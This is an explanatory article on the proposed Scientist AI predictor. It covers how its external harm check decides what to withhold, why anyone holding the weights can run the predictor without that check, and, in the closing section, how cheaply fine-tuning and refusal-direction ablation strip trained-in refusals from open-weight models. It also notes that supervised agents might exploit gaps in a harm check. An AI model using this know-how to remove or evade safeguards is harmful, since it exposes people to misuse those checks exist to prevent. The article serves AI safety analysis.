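# Removing the external refusal layer from a Scientist AI predictor whose weights are held locally

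## What is a Scientist AI predictor, and what does holding its weights mean?

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Its main author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is trying to build it. The core of the design is a neural network called the predictor. Separate software refuses dangerous requests by estimating whether an answer could do harm and withholding the risky ones. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore run it without that software.

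### The proposal

Today's language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, and then reinforcement learning adjusts them towards answers that earn a reward, such as the approval of human raters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that both stages can leave a model with goals nobody chose. Imitating people can carry over human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding results can favour deception when it helps the model earn the reward. The paper instead proposed a system that explains and predicts but does not act. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

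A Scientist AI has three proposed uses. Scientists could use it as a research tool. It could also check AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves) by estimating the probability that an action will cause harm before the agent takes it. And it could help researchers build more capable AI with less danger than using agents for the work. The 2025 paper contains no equations and reads as the case for a research programme.

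*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) formally defines the predictor and gives it the symbol Q. The predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability one reaches by starting from a fixed prior belief and updating it on all the data. A real network can only approximate this. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because "honest" in the paper means that the answer depends on the prior, the data and the network, and not on what the answer would bring about.

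Suppose a user gives the predictor the snow depth in a river's catchment and the April weather forecast as context, along with the statement "The river will flood the lower town this spring". The predictor returns a probability, such as 0.34, but no advice. To decide what to do, the user has to make further queries, such as how likely the flood would be if the town raised its embankment.

The predictor can compute that probability in two ways. A single pass through the network is fast, but the result may be inconsistent with the network's other answers. The predictor can also use a second learned component, the Explainer, which suggests relevant intermediate statements, such as "The ground will still be frozen when the snow melts". If the predictor gives frozen ground a probability of 0.3, and a flood a probability of 0.9 if the ground is frozen and 0.1 if it has thawed, the weighted average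 is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The law of total probability requires the two results to agree, and the proposed training penalises inconsistencies of this kind. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier language models, which have had no such training, meet the same requirement.

A Scientist AI predictor would train on much the same raw text as existing models, but the text would be labelled differently, as Bengio explained in a 2026 interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Most sentences enter the training data as reports that somebody said something, with the source and date where these are available. Only a small class of material, such as measurements and proofs, enters as fact. In Bengio's example, if many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they wrote it. One possible explanation is that the Earth is flat, but it is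 a poor one given everything else in the data. A user could then ask how likely it is that the Earth is flat and get a probability near zero, or ask how likely a member of a flat-Earth society is to say so and get a high one. Bengio argues that an ordinary language model can answer only the second kind of question, because it has learned what people would say.

Training must also never favour a predictor because of the effects its answers have on the world. The authors call this requirement consequence-invariance. From this and several other assumptions, they derive an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both are small enough to keep the product small, because serious harm would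 require many coordinated errors and training does not push the predictor towards them.

For this bound, Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one with more than a set probability of causing serious harm when deployed behind its harm check. They also exclude misuse, where people deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats the exclusion. Removing the check therefore does not refute the theorem, because the theorem only covers the predictor with the check in place.

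### Weights, hosted access and local copies

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which are then stored in files like any other data. Anyone with those files, a description of the network's structure and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI could use whatever network architecture works best and the same training techniques as current models. Its weights would then be the same kind of data as theirs, and just as easy to copy.

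Most people who use a large AI model have hosted access, which means the operator keeps the weights on its own machines and users send in queries and receive whatever the operator's software lets out. In the Scientist AI design, that software includes a scaffold, ordinary program code that sends queries to the predictor and controls what happens to the answers. The scaffold also runs the harm check, which Bengio and colleagues call the Guardrail. "External refusal layer" is a more descriptive name, since the check runs outside the network and its effect is to refuse. It queries the predictor for an estimate of how much harm releasing an answer would do. If the estimate is too high, the user receives a notice of "no prediction" instead of the probability.

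Someone using a hosted predictor cannot skip this step, because it runs on somebody else's computer. They can try to get round it with carefully worded queries, and Bengio concedes in the interview that no guardrail will ever be perfect against a determined adversary. But the operator can watch for such attempts, tighten the check or close the account.

The operator has none of these powers over a local copy. The weight holder, meaning anyone with a usable copy of the weights, chooses which programs run around the network and may choose to run none. The developer does not see the queries, and it cannot recall the copy or push a correction to a machine it does not control. The guarded predictor, which the developer would deploy, is the network plus the external refusal layer. The bare predictor is the same network without that layer. A weight holder can run either.

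People can come to hold weights in several ways, which differ in what comes with the file. The most open is public release, where the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. A developer releasing a Scientist AI predictor would presumably publish the scaffold and the refusal layer too, so that users had a working system, but users could then choose whether to run the layer. A licence that lets a customer run the model in its own data centre has the same technical effect, but the developer knows who the customer is and has a contract to enforce.

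A thief who steals only the weights gets the network without the refusal layer, so there is nothing to remove. The thief also lacks the scaffold, perhaps the Explainer (if the developer stores it separately), and any internal notes on how to phrase a query so that the network treats it as a question of fact. The published papers describe these parts in outline. No finished system exists yet, so nobody knows how much work it would take to rebuild them.

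A thief who also takes the surrounding code has everything the developer uses to run the guarded predictor, including the refusal layer, and can run the predictor without that layer. This is the worst of the cases for the developer, because the stolen system works immediately and the thief can also learn from the code how the harm check works.

Bengio treats such cases as plausible. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he told CBS News that AI models in general "can be leaked" and their methods copied. In the earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said of his own design that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". He concluded that technical safety is not enough and that countries will need agreements on managing misuse and the power that advanced AI confers.

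The intended uses could also create more copies of the weights without any theft. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in a Canadian publication, describes the Scientist AI's first job as watching over other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such a monitor could run on LawZero's machines or on each company's own, and in the second case every such company would hold the weights.

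### Where a refusal can live

An ordinary chatbot will usually refuse to help with a weapon. The network generates that refusal as it does any other reply, because training has adjusted its weights to refuse such requests. Anyone who copies the weights also copies this trained-in safeguard, but not an external safeguard, which is a separate program that inspects the network's inputs or outputs.

To remove a trained-in safeguard, a weight holder has to change either the network's weights or the signals that pass through it as it runs. One way to change the weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers routinely use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a new task, but it can also weaken a safeguard added by earlier training.

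Many deployed systems have both kinds of protection. Companies already use monitors on their models, and Bengio described two types to 80,000 Hours. Some are small networks that learn to recognise a particular harm, and a clever enough agent may find their blind spots. Others are full-scale language models, which are harder to fool, but he thinks nobody can trust them to be honest. He proposes the Scientist AI predictor as a better monitor, and in his design it would also supply the harm estimates used to check its own answers.

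The design is distinctive because it leaves refusal entirely to software outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow the deployment software to veto an answer on safety grounds, but they rule out any training signal that would reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor's task is to return an accurate probability for any statement it receives, including statements about dangerous things, and it never learns to decline.

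### How far the project has got

There is no public sign of a full-scale Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant. Its output so far is mainly theory and experiments on other people's models, and *LawZero's Research* page describes the system as still being built. An experimental study listed there tests whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. This may be useful groundwork, but the study does not build a predictor. The relabelling of the training text is central to the design, but the formal paper states only what it must achieve and does not supply a finished algorithm.

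Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to begin with a rough version that probably would not meet the conditions of the mathematical argument, and to show on small or fine-tuned models that honesty improves without loss of ability. A predictor used as a monitor could be fairly small. The later version, an agent built on the same principles, would need computing on the scale of the leading companies, which he said a small nonprofit could not afford.

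Money has since become less of an obstacle. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating "core components" of the system at scale. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Bengio told CBS News that the organisation had turned towards shorter-term goals because dangerous capabilities were arriving sooner than he had expected. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Unannounced prototypes may well exist, and the first products may not match the design in the papers.

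For now, any claim about removing the external refusal layer has to be inferred from that design. If the layer is not in the weights, a copy of the weights does not contain it, and no experiment is needed to establish that. Claims about how capable or dangerous the predictor would be without the layer are much weaker, since nobody outside LawZero has one to test. More is known about trained-in safeguards, because open-weight models that have them have been available for years and researchers have measured what it takes to remove them.

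## How does the external refusal layer decide what to withhold?

Bengio and his co-authors have described two versions of the external refusal layer's rule in enough detail to work through by hand. The 2025 version tests an output against a safety rule that is written in ordinary language and may have several meanings. The 2026 version compares how likely one specified harmful event is if the scaffold releases the answer with how likely it is if the scaffold withholds it.

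### The 2025 version: one rule, several readings

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues present the check mainly as a way to supervise another AI system. They add that a second instance of the Scientist AI could supervise the first in the same way.

In an invented example, the safety rule is "Do not help anyone damage public infrastructure", and an AI system is about to tell a user which stretch of a town's embankment is weakest. The Scientist AI first generates plausible readings of the rule. A narrow reading forbids only instructions for causing damage, a broader one also forbids pointing out a target, and the broadest forbids publishing any weakness, whoever is asking.

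Next, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of these readings. If the probabilities for the separate readings are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, the probability of violating at least one cannot be lower than 0.30. Finally, the check compares the estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the check rejects the output.

Averaging the three probabilities would have given about 0.12, and the output would have passed. The 2025 check is stricter because one plausible reading is enough to block an output that the other readings permit. Its results therefore depend heavily on which readings count as plausible, since almost anything breaks almost any rule under some reading.

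The same paper adds a check on the question. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the statement are both true, divided by the probability that the premise is true. If the premise contradicts itself, both numbers are zero and any answer satisfies the definition. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because a predictor free to return any number could steer its users. They propose rejecting impossible premises. Very improbable premises can also give unstable answers, so the check may reject those too, especially where harm could follow, or pass the query to a person.

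The reasoning behind this caution goes back to an earlier theoretical paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). It considers several theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm can understate the risk, because the correct theory may be among the few that predict more harm. Using the highest estimate instead never understates the true risk.

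Because theories differ in plausibility, the paper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then adopts the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. In an invented example, three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probabilities of harm under them are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the cautious estimate is 0.5, compared with a posterior-weighted average of 0.062.

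Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent observations from one unchanging source, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, and it does not establish how many observations are enough. Both their paper and the 2026 version represent harm as a single yes-or-no event, H.

### The 2026 version: release compared with withholding

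In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to the designers, who state it in ordinary language. The paper's examples include that the deployed system has reduced people's ability to inspect or shut it down, and that it has concentrated economic or political resources in one actor's hands beyond a set level.

The wording of H can still be ambiguous. Under the 2026 rule, a reading of H that makes the answer dangerous raises the predictor's estimate in proportion to how plausible that reading is, whereas under the 2025 check it could block the answer by itself.

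The scaffold must choose which number it would release before it can check the answer. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. For example, if the predictor gives a flood a probability of 0.34, the town may raise its embankment, which makes the flood less likely. The scaffold therefore looks for a value that the predictor would still return after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If several values qualify, the scaffold can pick the one with the lowest estimated risk of H. If none do, it can pick the one that comes closest. Under the Scientist AI design, every such choice must follow explicit, audited criteria.

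The scaffold then queries the predictor about H twice, with the same background information about the deployment each time. One query supposes that the scaffold releases the answer, and the other supposes that it withholds the answer. The paper treats each supposition as an intervention, meaning that the predictor estimates what would follow from the act and infers nothing from the fact that the act took place. Otherwise, the predictor might rate withholding as riskier, because a withheld answer is a sign that the question was dangerous.

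The rule compares the two results as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of about −2.2. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Adding 0.69, for example, doubles them. The quantity that matters is

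rise = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if it is withheld.

If the rise is above a threshold, α, the scaffold outputs "noprediction". Otherwise it releases the predictor's value unchanged.

Here are three invented cases with α set at 0.2:

| Probability of H if withheld | Probability of H if released | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.41 | withheld |
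| 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | released |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.18 | released |

In the top row, the odds rise from about 0.0010 to about 0.0015. Their ratio is 1.5, which has a natural logarithm of 0.41, so the scaffold withholds the answer. In the middle row the ratio is only 1.1, so the scaffold releases the answer.

The released answer in the bottom row adds four percentage points to the probability of H, eighty times the increase that got an answer withheld in the top row. This happens because a threshold on log-odds limits the factor by which an answer may multiply the odds (about 1.22 when α is 0.2) but sets no fixed limit on the added probability. That suits rare catastrophes, where multiplying a tiny risk by 1.5 is a reason to withhold an answer. If H is already fairly likely, designers would need a much smaller α to get the same protection.

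### One answer and a whole deployment

α applies to one answer at a time. The paper has a separate threshold, A_safe, for everything the guarded predictor releases over a deployment. It caps how far all those releases together may raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that answered "noprediction" every time. This is the threshold behind the paper's definition of a dangerous predictor.

The two thresholds also rely on different estimates. The scaffold runs a query to get the predictor's own estimates and compares them with α. The total in the theorem is measured against the ideal Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute exactly. The scaffold therefore cannot simply check whether a deployment has exceeded A_safe, which is a standard for certifying the system.

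Answers that each pass the α test can still add up to a large risk. Suppose fifty releases each raise the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects add. The log-odds then rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A probability of 0.0010 becomes roughly 0.13, although every answer was well under the threshold of 0.2. Real effects may not add this way, since some answers would overlap and others might be dangerous only in combination.

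Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They add a separate assumption that the ideal posterior keeps the whole deployment within A_safe, which does not follow from the rule for single answers. Anyone building a real system would have to show how the rise from each answer relates to the total. The developer could then divide A_safe among the expected releases. If the effects added, and A_safe were 1 for fifty releases, each could use 0.02, and the scaffold would withhold the answer in the middle row of the table. A running budget is another option, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

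The scaffold would have to track any running budget, as well as answers that are harmless separately but harmful together, because the predictor keeps no memory between queries. The predictor can take earlier releases into account only if the scaffold includes them in the background information, which is harder to do when someone spreads related questions over several accounts.

### The same network answers and estimates harm

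The paper defines the Guardrail as a Scientist AI predictor that estimates the risks of candidate outputs, so the design has no separately trained harm detector. For the flood forecast, the scaffold runs the predictor at least once to obtain the forecast and twice more to obtain the probabilities of H. The 2025 paper describes a second instance, but a predictor without memory gives the same results whether one instance handles all the queries or several instances with the same weights share them.

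Apart from those extra queries, the layer consists of the wording of H, the background information, the value of α, a subtraction and a comparison. LawZero describes the code around the predictor as "separate, auditable", and an auditor could read these parts and confirm that they implement the intended rule. The auditor could not judge from the code whether the harm estimates are accurate, because the knowledge behind them is in the weights. A weight holder who runs the predictor without the layer never receives "noprediction", because the scaffold issues that notice.

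Using one network for both prediction and harm detection lets the detector use what the predictor has learned. A detector needs to have learned about embankments to estimate what people might do with an answer about one, and a small detector trained separately might have learned much less than the model it supervises. Training can also include questions about harmful outcomes without breaking consequence-invariance, which forbids favouring a predictor for the effects of its answers but allows training it to predict those effects.

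The answer and the harm estimate can be wrong for the same reason. If the predictor greatly underestimates how easily an embankment fails, it will also underestimate the danger of telling someone where to dig. Bengio and colleagues reply that one such mistake rarely produces the kind of harm their argument covers. They imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Such harm might require a wrong "safe" estimate on 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

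The authors call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. That caveat matters more than the figure, because one misunderstanding of how vulnerable people respond to flattery could produce the same wrong estimate in thousands of similar conversations, and those errors would not be independent. The argument also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. If the training data contain no evidence of a hazard, the layer has no basis for withholding an answer because of it.

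The rule also needs very precise estimates. In the top row of the table, the decision depends on a difference of 0.0005 between two small probabilities. An error of that size would hardly matter in a flood forecast, but here it could lead the layer to release a dangerous answer. The paper's main accuracy assumption is that errors in probability shrink as training continues, but when a probability is close to zero, a small error in it can still be a large error in log-odds.

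Comparing two estimates from the same network helps to some extent, because an error shared by both cancels. If the predictor doubles both probabilities in the top row, to 0.0020 and 0.0030, the log-odds still rise by 0.41. An error in only one estimate would change that result. The paper recommends adding a safety margin based on the likely error, and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. With α at 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, the scaffold would release only answers that raised the log-odds by 0.15 or less. The paper also suggests, as future work, estimating the predictor's error separately, so that the threshold could tighten where the predictor is least reliable.

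### Choosing the harm, and making "noprediction" safe

The layer checks only for H, so an answer that helps a fraudster will pass if H is about infrastructure. Making H very broad does not solve this. If H is "someone is injured in a flood this year", its probability is already close to 1, and a single answer will hardly change it. The designers need an H broad enough to cover the harms they care about but specific enough for one answer to make a measurable difference.

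Bengio and colleagues call the choice of a harm definition, H, an important and very difficult normative question, and they do not try to settle it. A definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would, they write, "on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that H can be imperfect because it affects only the Guardrail and the analysis of the system. This is convincing about the predictor, since training gives it no reason to look for gaps in the definition. It is less convincing about people who want a harmful answer and AI agents that the layer supervises, because both may have a reason to look. The 2024 paper describes the related danger that an agent might act so that the system records no harm although harm has occurred.

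*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit for language models that can produce any finite string of text. A computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. If no such algorithm exists, any computable guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

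The theorem does not apply directly to the 2026 predictor because its queries have a maximum length and its answers are numbers of fixed precision. The number of possible cases is finite, so in principle every case could be decided from a complete list. Nobody could draw up such a list, so the layer relies on estimates that will sometimes block a harmless answer or release a dangerous one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also points out that a guard that stops every unsafe output may create risk through what it excludes.

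That point matters for the 2026 rule because its baseline is what happens when the scaffold withholds the answer. A small rise in log-odds means only that releasing the answer is not much worse than withholding it, and both may be dangerous. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the scaffold releases an answer although H has a 34 per cent chance of happening. Bengio and colleagues therefore require withholding to be the safe default.

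Suppose the town asks whether the river will flood tonight, and the designers have defined H as sabotage of public infrastructure. A forecast that would slightly help a saboteur could raise the log-odds of H by more than α, and the scaffold would then withhold it. The calculation would not include any deaths in the flood, because they are not part of H. The designers could add flood deaths to H, or make "noprediction" trigger a safe fallback, such as a call to the forecaster on duty.

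## What is left when someone runs the predictor without the layer?

Removing the external refusal layer leaves the predictor intact. The predictor gives the same answers as before and also answers the questions the layer would have blocked. Bengio and colleagues say they do not intend to deploy the predictor by itself because this "could lead to misuse".

### The layer needs the predictor, but the predictor does not need the layer

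The formal paper defines the predictor as a function that takes a query and returns a number between 0 and 1. It then uses that function to define the guarded predictor, which outputs either the predictor's number or "noprediction". The layer chooses between them using harm estimates that also come from the predictor, so it cannot work alone. Removing the layer leaves the predictor working, because the layer acts only after the network has produced a number.

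Someone who holds the weights can therefore run the predictor without the layer and without any retraining, and it is just as accurate because the weights are the same. It also takes less compute to run, because it skips the two extra queries about harm. Removing a trained-in safeguard, by contrast, means interfering with the network itself.

Someone who discards the entire scaffold loses a few useful functions, such as searching for forecasts that stay accurate after publication and rejecting impossible premises. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how reliable its own answers are and could reject questions it cannot answer reliably. But someone who holds the weights could keep or rebuild all these functions and leave out only the harm check.

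### What this means for each kind of weight holder

Anyone who receives the layer along with the weights, whether by download, licence or theft, can run the bare predictor by leaving the layer out. A thief who takes only the weights has the bare predictor from the start. Making the layer harder to switch off therefore offers limited protection. For example, the developer could write the scaffold so that it won't start without the harm check. That might stop a customer who relies on the developer's software, but it wouldn't stop a thief who never had that software or anyone willing to write a replacement.

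Companies that buy a monitor could also become weight holders. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models and limits their worst behaviour. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, also hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build LawZero's methods into their systems. A customer that runs such a monitor on its own machines has a predictor that can also answer questions unrelated to harm, since the design uses one network for user questions and harm questions. The monitor may know little about other subjects, though, because Bengio expects it to specialise in predicting harm and therefore need less computing than a general predictor.

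### Obstacles that are not safeguards

Someone who holds the weights still needs a computer that can run the network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early experiments could use models with fewer than ten billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, ten billion weights take 20 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end graphics card. A predictor as large as the leading commercial models would need many such cards. Renting them leaves records with the supplier.

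The holder also has to phrase queries correctly. The predictor accepts only statements that are true or false, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" but not "Red is the best color." The query must also be about the world, not about what people would say. In the full system, the scaffold turns a user's question into a suitable query. Without the scaffold, the holder would have to do this by hand or write a program for it.

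These obstacles reduce the number of people who could use stolen weights, especially if the model is large. But they delay harmless uses such as flood forecasting as much as they delay sabotage. Once a holder has the hardware and a working program, asking a dangerous question takes no more effort than asking a harmless one. A safeguard has to make dangerous requests harder than harmless ones, and in the Scientist AI design only the external refusal layer does that.

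### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper is about the risk that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. Its definition of a dangerous predictor compares the guarded predictor, not the bare one, with a system that always answers "noprediction".

Suppose the harmful event H has a probability of 0.0010 if the scaffold withholds every answer, 0.0012 with the guarded predictor, and 0.0100 if people can ask the bare predictor anything. The guarded deployment raises the log-odds by about 0.18, and the bare one by about 2.3. If A_safe, the limit for a whole deployment, is 1, the paper's definition would not class this predictor as dangerous, although using it without the layer multiplies the odds of harm by about ten.

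One could rewrite the definition for the bare predictor and the proof would still work, but the resulting bound would probably be useless. The bound depends on dangerous predictors being rare, which Bengio and colleagues expect because getting serious harm past the layer would take many coordinated errors. Without the layer, harm may require no errors at all, because a saboteur can benefit from a correct answer. Even a predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly could then count as dangerous. Training would move the network towards that predictor, so dangerous predictors might be common among the most accurate ones.

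The paper also has a simpler argument, which covers only what happens as training approaches its ideal result. It does not show that the bare predictor is safe either, because it assumes that the ideal posterior is safe when deployed behind the layer.

Besides deliberate misuse, the paper leaves out hostile queries, AI agents built on the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact. Anyone who holds the weights can create any of these situations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio compared the safety he hopes for with a figure of 99.999 per cent, then added that he was "only talking about deceptive behaviour".

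### Honest answers for any user

Removing the layer does not weaken the paper's case for the predictor's accuracy. The paper argues that, with enough data and computing, the predictor's probabilities approach the Bayesian posterior, and that it rarely gives a confident answer where the posterior is uncertain. The reasons for expecting the predictor to have no goals of its own also still apply, because they concern how the developer trained it.

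The accuracy result applies to the distribution of queries expected in deployment, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. A weight holder with unusual questions may therefore get worse answers than the developer's tests would suggest. Running the bare predictor does not change its weights, but a holder who trains it further and rewards it for the results of its answers no longer meets the argument's conditions and could give it goals.

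The predictor's honesty helps anyone who can query it. An engineer who wants to repair an embankment and a saboteur who wants to breach it might both submit the statement "The northern stretch will fail first if the river rises by two metres". Given the same context, both get the same probability. The predictor has no tendency to mislead the saboteur to protect the town, because an honest answer, in the paper's sense, cannot depend on its consequences. The same property is meant to stop the predictor from manipulating its users.

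Calibration makes the answers more useful still. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.3 are true. Bengio says that current frontier models are often too confident, so a saboteur who relies on one may waste time on a wrong answer. A calibrated predictor would let the saboteur tell which answers to trust. The design also requires a minimum share of training to go to questions about whether releasing an answer makes H more likely. The layer depends on what the predictor learns from those questions, and that knowledge stays in the weights when the layer is removed.

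The bare predictor outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true, and somebody has to supply the statement. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could in principle use an accurate predictor to generate ordinary text, by asking how likely each possible next word is, so the predictor may not be much less dangerous than a chatbot that gives detailed instructions. They have not tested this method, and it might be slow. Anyone who also has the Explainer can use it to propose relevant statements for the predictor to assess.

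The predictor could also help with planning. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one can build an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal. In his design, the agent would also have to satisfy a safety goal, but a weight holder could leave that out. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned an earlier criticism that this makes a predictor too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that a developer who controls both the planning and the harm check can train them together, so that the planner does not learn to exploit mistakes in the check. That answers the criticism for a system the developer runs, but not for one where a weight holder builds the planner and omits the check.

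### Bengio's concession and his reply

In the same interview, Bengio said that somebody could just remove the guardrail. He was explaining why he had become more worried about people using AI to seize power. He thinks he has found a way to prevent unintended loss of control, but he called deliberate removal of the guardrail "equally dangerous". He was describing a person who wants AI to replace humanity and did not discuss stolen weights, but anyone who holds the weights could also remove the guardrail.

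He replied by calling for international agreements. In the simplest treaty he described, countries that develop advanced AI would agree to do so safely, perhaps with methods like Scientist AI. They would promise not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and would share its benefits. He would prefer a coalition of governments to control the most powerful systems, so that no single government or company could control them. Because the parties may not trust each other, he also wants more research on software and hardware that would let them verify compliance.

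Wiblin objected that a coalition could itself oppress other countries, or that one member could take it over. Bengio suggested starting with democracies that accept clear commitments, and admitted he could not guarantee success.

The reply is reasonable for governments and large companies, which treaties and national laws can reach, but much weaker for a copy already in private hands. An agreement could require its members to protect their weights and punish theft, though Bengio's outline did not include this. Even then, the agreement could not restore the layer on a machine that nobody can find.

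### Guards attached to other developers' models

The same asymmetry applies when the predictor monitors another company's AI, as LawZero proposes. If that AI is an open-weight model, the monitor protects only the deployments whose operators choose to use it, because anyone can download the model and run it without the monitor.

LawZero may also make an early monitor by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model, which Bengio described as a short-term plan. The original model would already be public, so someone who stole the fine-tuned version would gain mainly what the fine-tuning added, such as better calibrated estimates of harm.

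The filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion is an early example of an optional external safeguard. Stability AI and its partners released the generator's weights in August 2022, along with the filter, which checked finished images and blanked out those it classed as sexually explicit. People could run the generator on their own computers without the filter, and versions that omitted it soon circulated. Leaving it out did not affect image quality, because the filter acted only after the generator had finished. For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI removed much of the explicit material from the training images, which changed what the generator itself could produce.

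The filter was much cruder than the proposed Scientist AI layer. It covered sexual content but not violence, and it did not estimate the consequences of releasing an image. A more sophisticated filter would have worked better for people who kept it on, but it would have been no harder to leave out.

Developers of open-weight language models have since published separate guard models, which classify users' requests or the main model's replies as safe or unsafe. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. In 2025, it released Llama Guard 4 for text and images, Google released ShieldGemma 2 for images, and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard for text. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language, much as the designers of a Scientist AI would write H. OpenAI fine-tuned it from its open-weight gpt-oss models,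 which work without it.

These guard models help a business keep harmful material out of its own service, but they do not restrain someone who downloads only the main model. That person may still meet refusals, because the main model usually has trained-in safeguards too. The bare Scientist AI predictor would have no trained-in refusals, so the first version of Stable Diffusion is the closer comparison.

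## How cheaply are trained-in safeguards removed from open-weight models?

Removing the trained-in safeguards from an open-weight model takes some skill but very little money. Published computing costs range from under a dollar to a few hundred dollars, and the work can take minutes. Researchers have repeatedly produced modified models that answer harmful requests and keep most of their general ability. How much dangerous help such a model can give is less certain, because few tests have measured that directly.

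### Why trained-in refusals are shallow

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training. Bengio is one of the paper's many authors.

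Safety training mostly changes whether a model answers a request, while the knowledge behind the answer stays in the weights. For example, a model that has learned river engineering may be rewarded for refusing to help breach an embankment. It can learn to recognise and decline such requests. Nothing in the training requires it to lose what it learned about how embankments fail, and losing it would worsen the model's answers to harmless questions, such as how to repair one.

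Some researchers have tried to suppress the knowledge itself through further training, called unlearning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. If each example had 500 words, 100 would total 50,000 words. That is probably too little to teach a model a technical subject from scratch, so the unlearning had presumably hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it.

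The figure of 100 examples applies to techniques that researchers designed to withstand modification, though people sometimes quote it as the number needed to remove any safeguard. Ordinary refusals have no such protection. The figure counts only training examples and does not measure how useful the models were afterwards.

### Two ways to remove a refusal

Fine-tuning changes the weights until the tendency to refuse fades. It requires a set of examples, some familiarity with training software, and usually more computing power than running the model does. Newer techniques have reduced the computing needed by adjusting only a small part of the network.

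Refusal-direction ablation involves no further training. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in many chat models depend largely on one internal signal, and that suppressing it stops most refusals. The main expense is a machine that can run the model. The method requires a different skill, knowing how to find the signal, but someone who has it can write software that lets others use the method. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists this technique among those that have made tampering more accessible.

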